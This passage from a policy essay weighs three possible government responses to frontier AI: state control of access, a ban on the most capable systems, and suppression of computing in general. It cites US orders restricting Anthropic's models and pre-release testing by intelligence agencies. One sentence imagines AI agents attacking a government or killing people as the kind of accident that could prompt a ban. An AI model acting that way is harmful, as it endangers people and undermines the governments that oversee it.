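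| State monopoly, or close state control | Leaders fear AI in other people's hands and can control access to it | US orders restricting Anthropic's models; testing by intelligence agencies | Private companies own the models and sell them worldwide |
| General suppression of computing | Everything a ban needs, and the limit spreads to ordinary machines and research | Almost nothing in the leading AI countries | Every government depends on computers |

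State control requires the smallest change in what leaders now believe. They can favor it without thinking that AI is too dangerous for anyone, and rivalry with another country makes it more attractive. The American government has already used it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. That article also cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) says that the government briefly banned one of Anthropic's models, which may have been part of the same episode.

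American intelligence agencies also test some frontier models before release, under a scheme that companies join voluntarily. An agency that sees a model first can learn what it is good for and ask the company to hold it back. Once anyone can download a model, the company can no longer hold it back, so officials who want this control will probably come to dislike downloadable models.

A complete monopoly, like the one Congress created over nuclear material in 1946, looks much less likely. Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November, and it has customers all over the world. Taking over such a company would destroy much of the income a government hopes to tax. Officials can get most of what they want by controlling who may use the strongest models while the company keeps paying for them.

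A ban on the most capable systems would require leaders in both Washington and Beijing to change their minds. An accident much worse than the Hugging Face attack might persuade them, particularly if agents attacked a government or killed people. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He may be right that they should, but governments more often act after an accident. An American accident could also lead Beijing to conclude that its rival was careless and that China should hurry.

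Without an agreement with China, such an accident would probably bring at most an American pause of months, with pressure to end it as soon as Chinese companies caught up. With one, a ban on the largest training runs could last for years, but its supporters would have to keep extending it to smaller runs or stop the research that made those possible.

The claim that leaders would suppress computing in general has the least support. It depends on every premise, including the doubtful ones about rivals and enforcement, and such suppression would deprive leaders of the computers they use to govern and fight. Since the United States and China keep their most valued AI in data centers, a frightened government could restrict those centers without restricting the computers in homes, schools and payroll offices.
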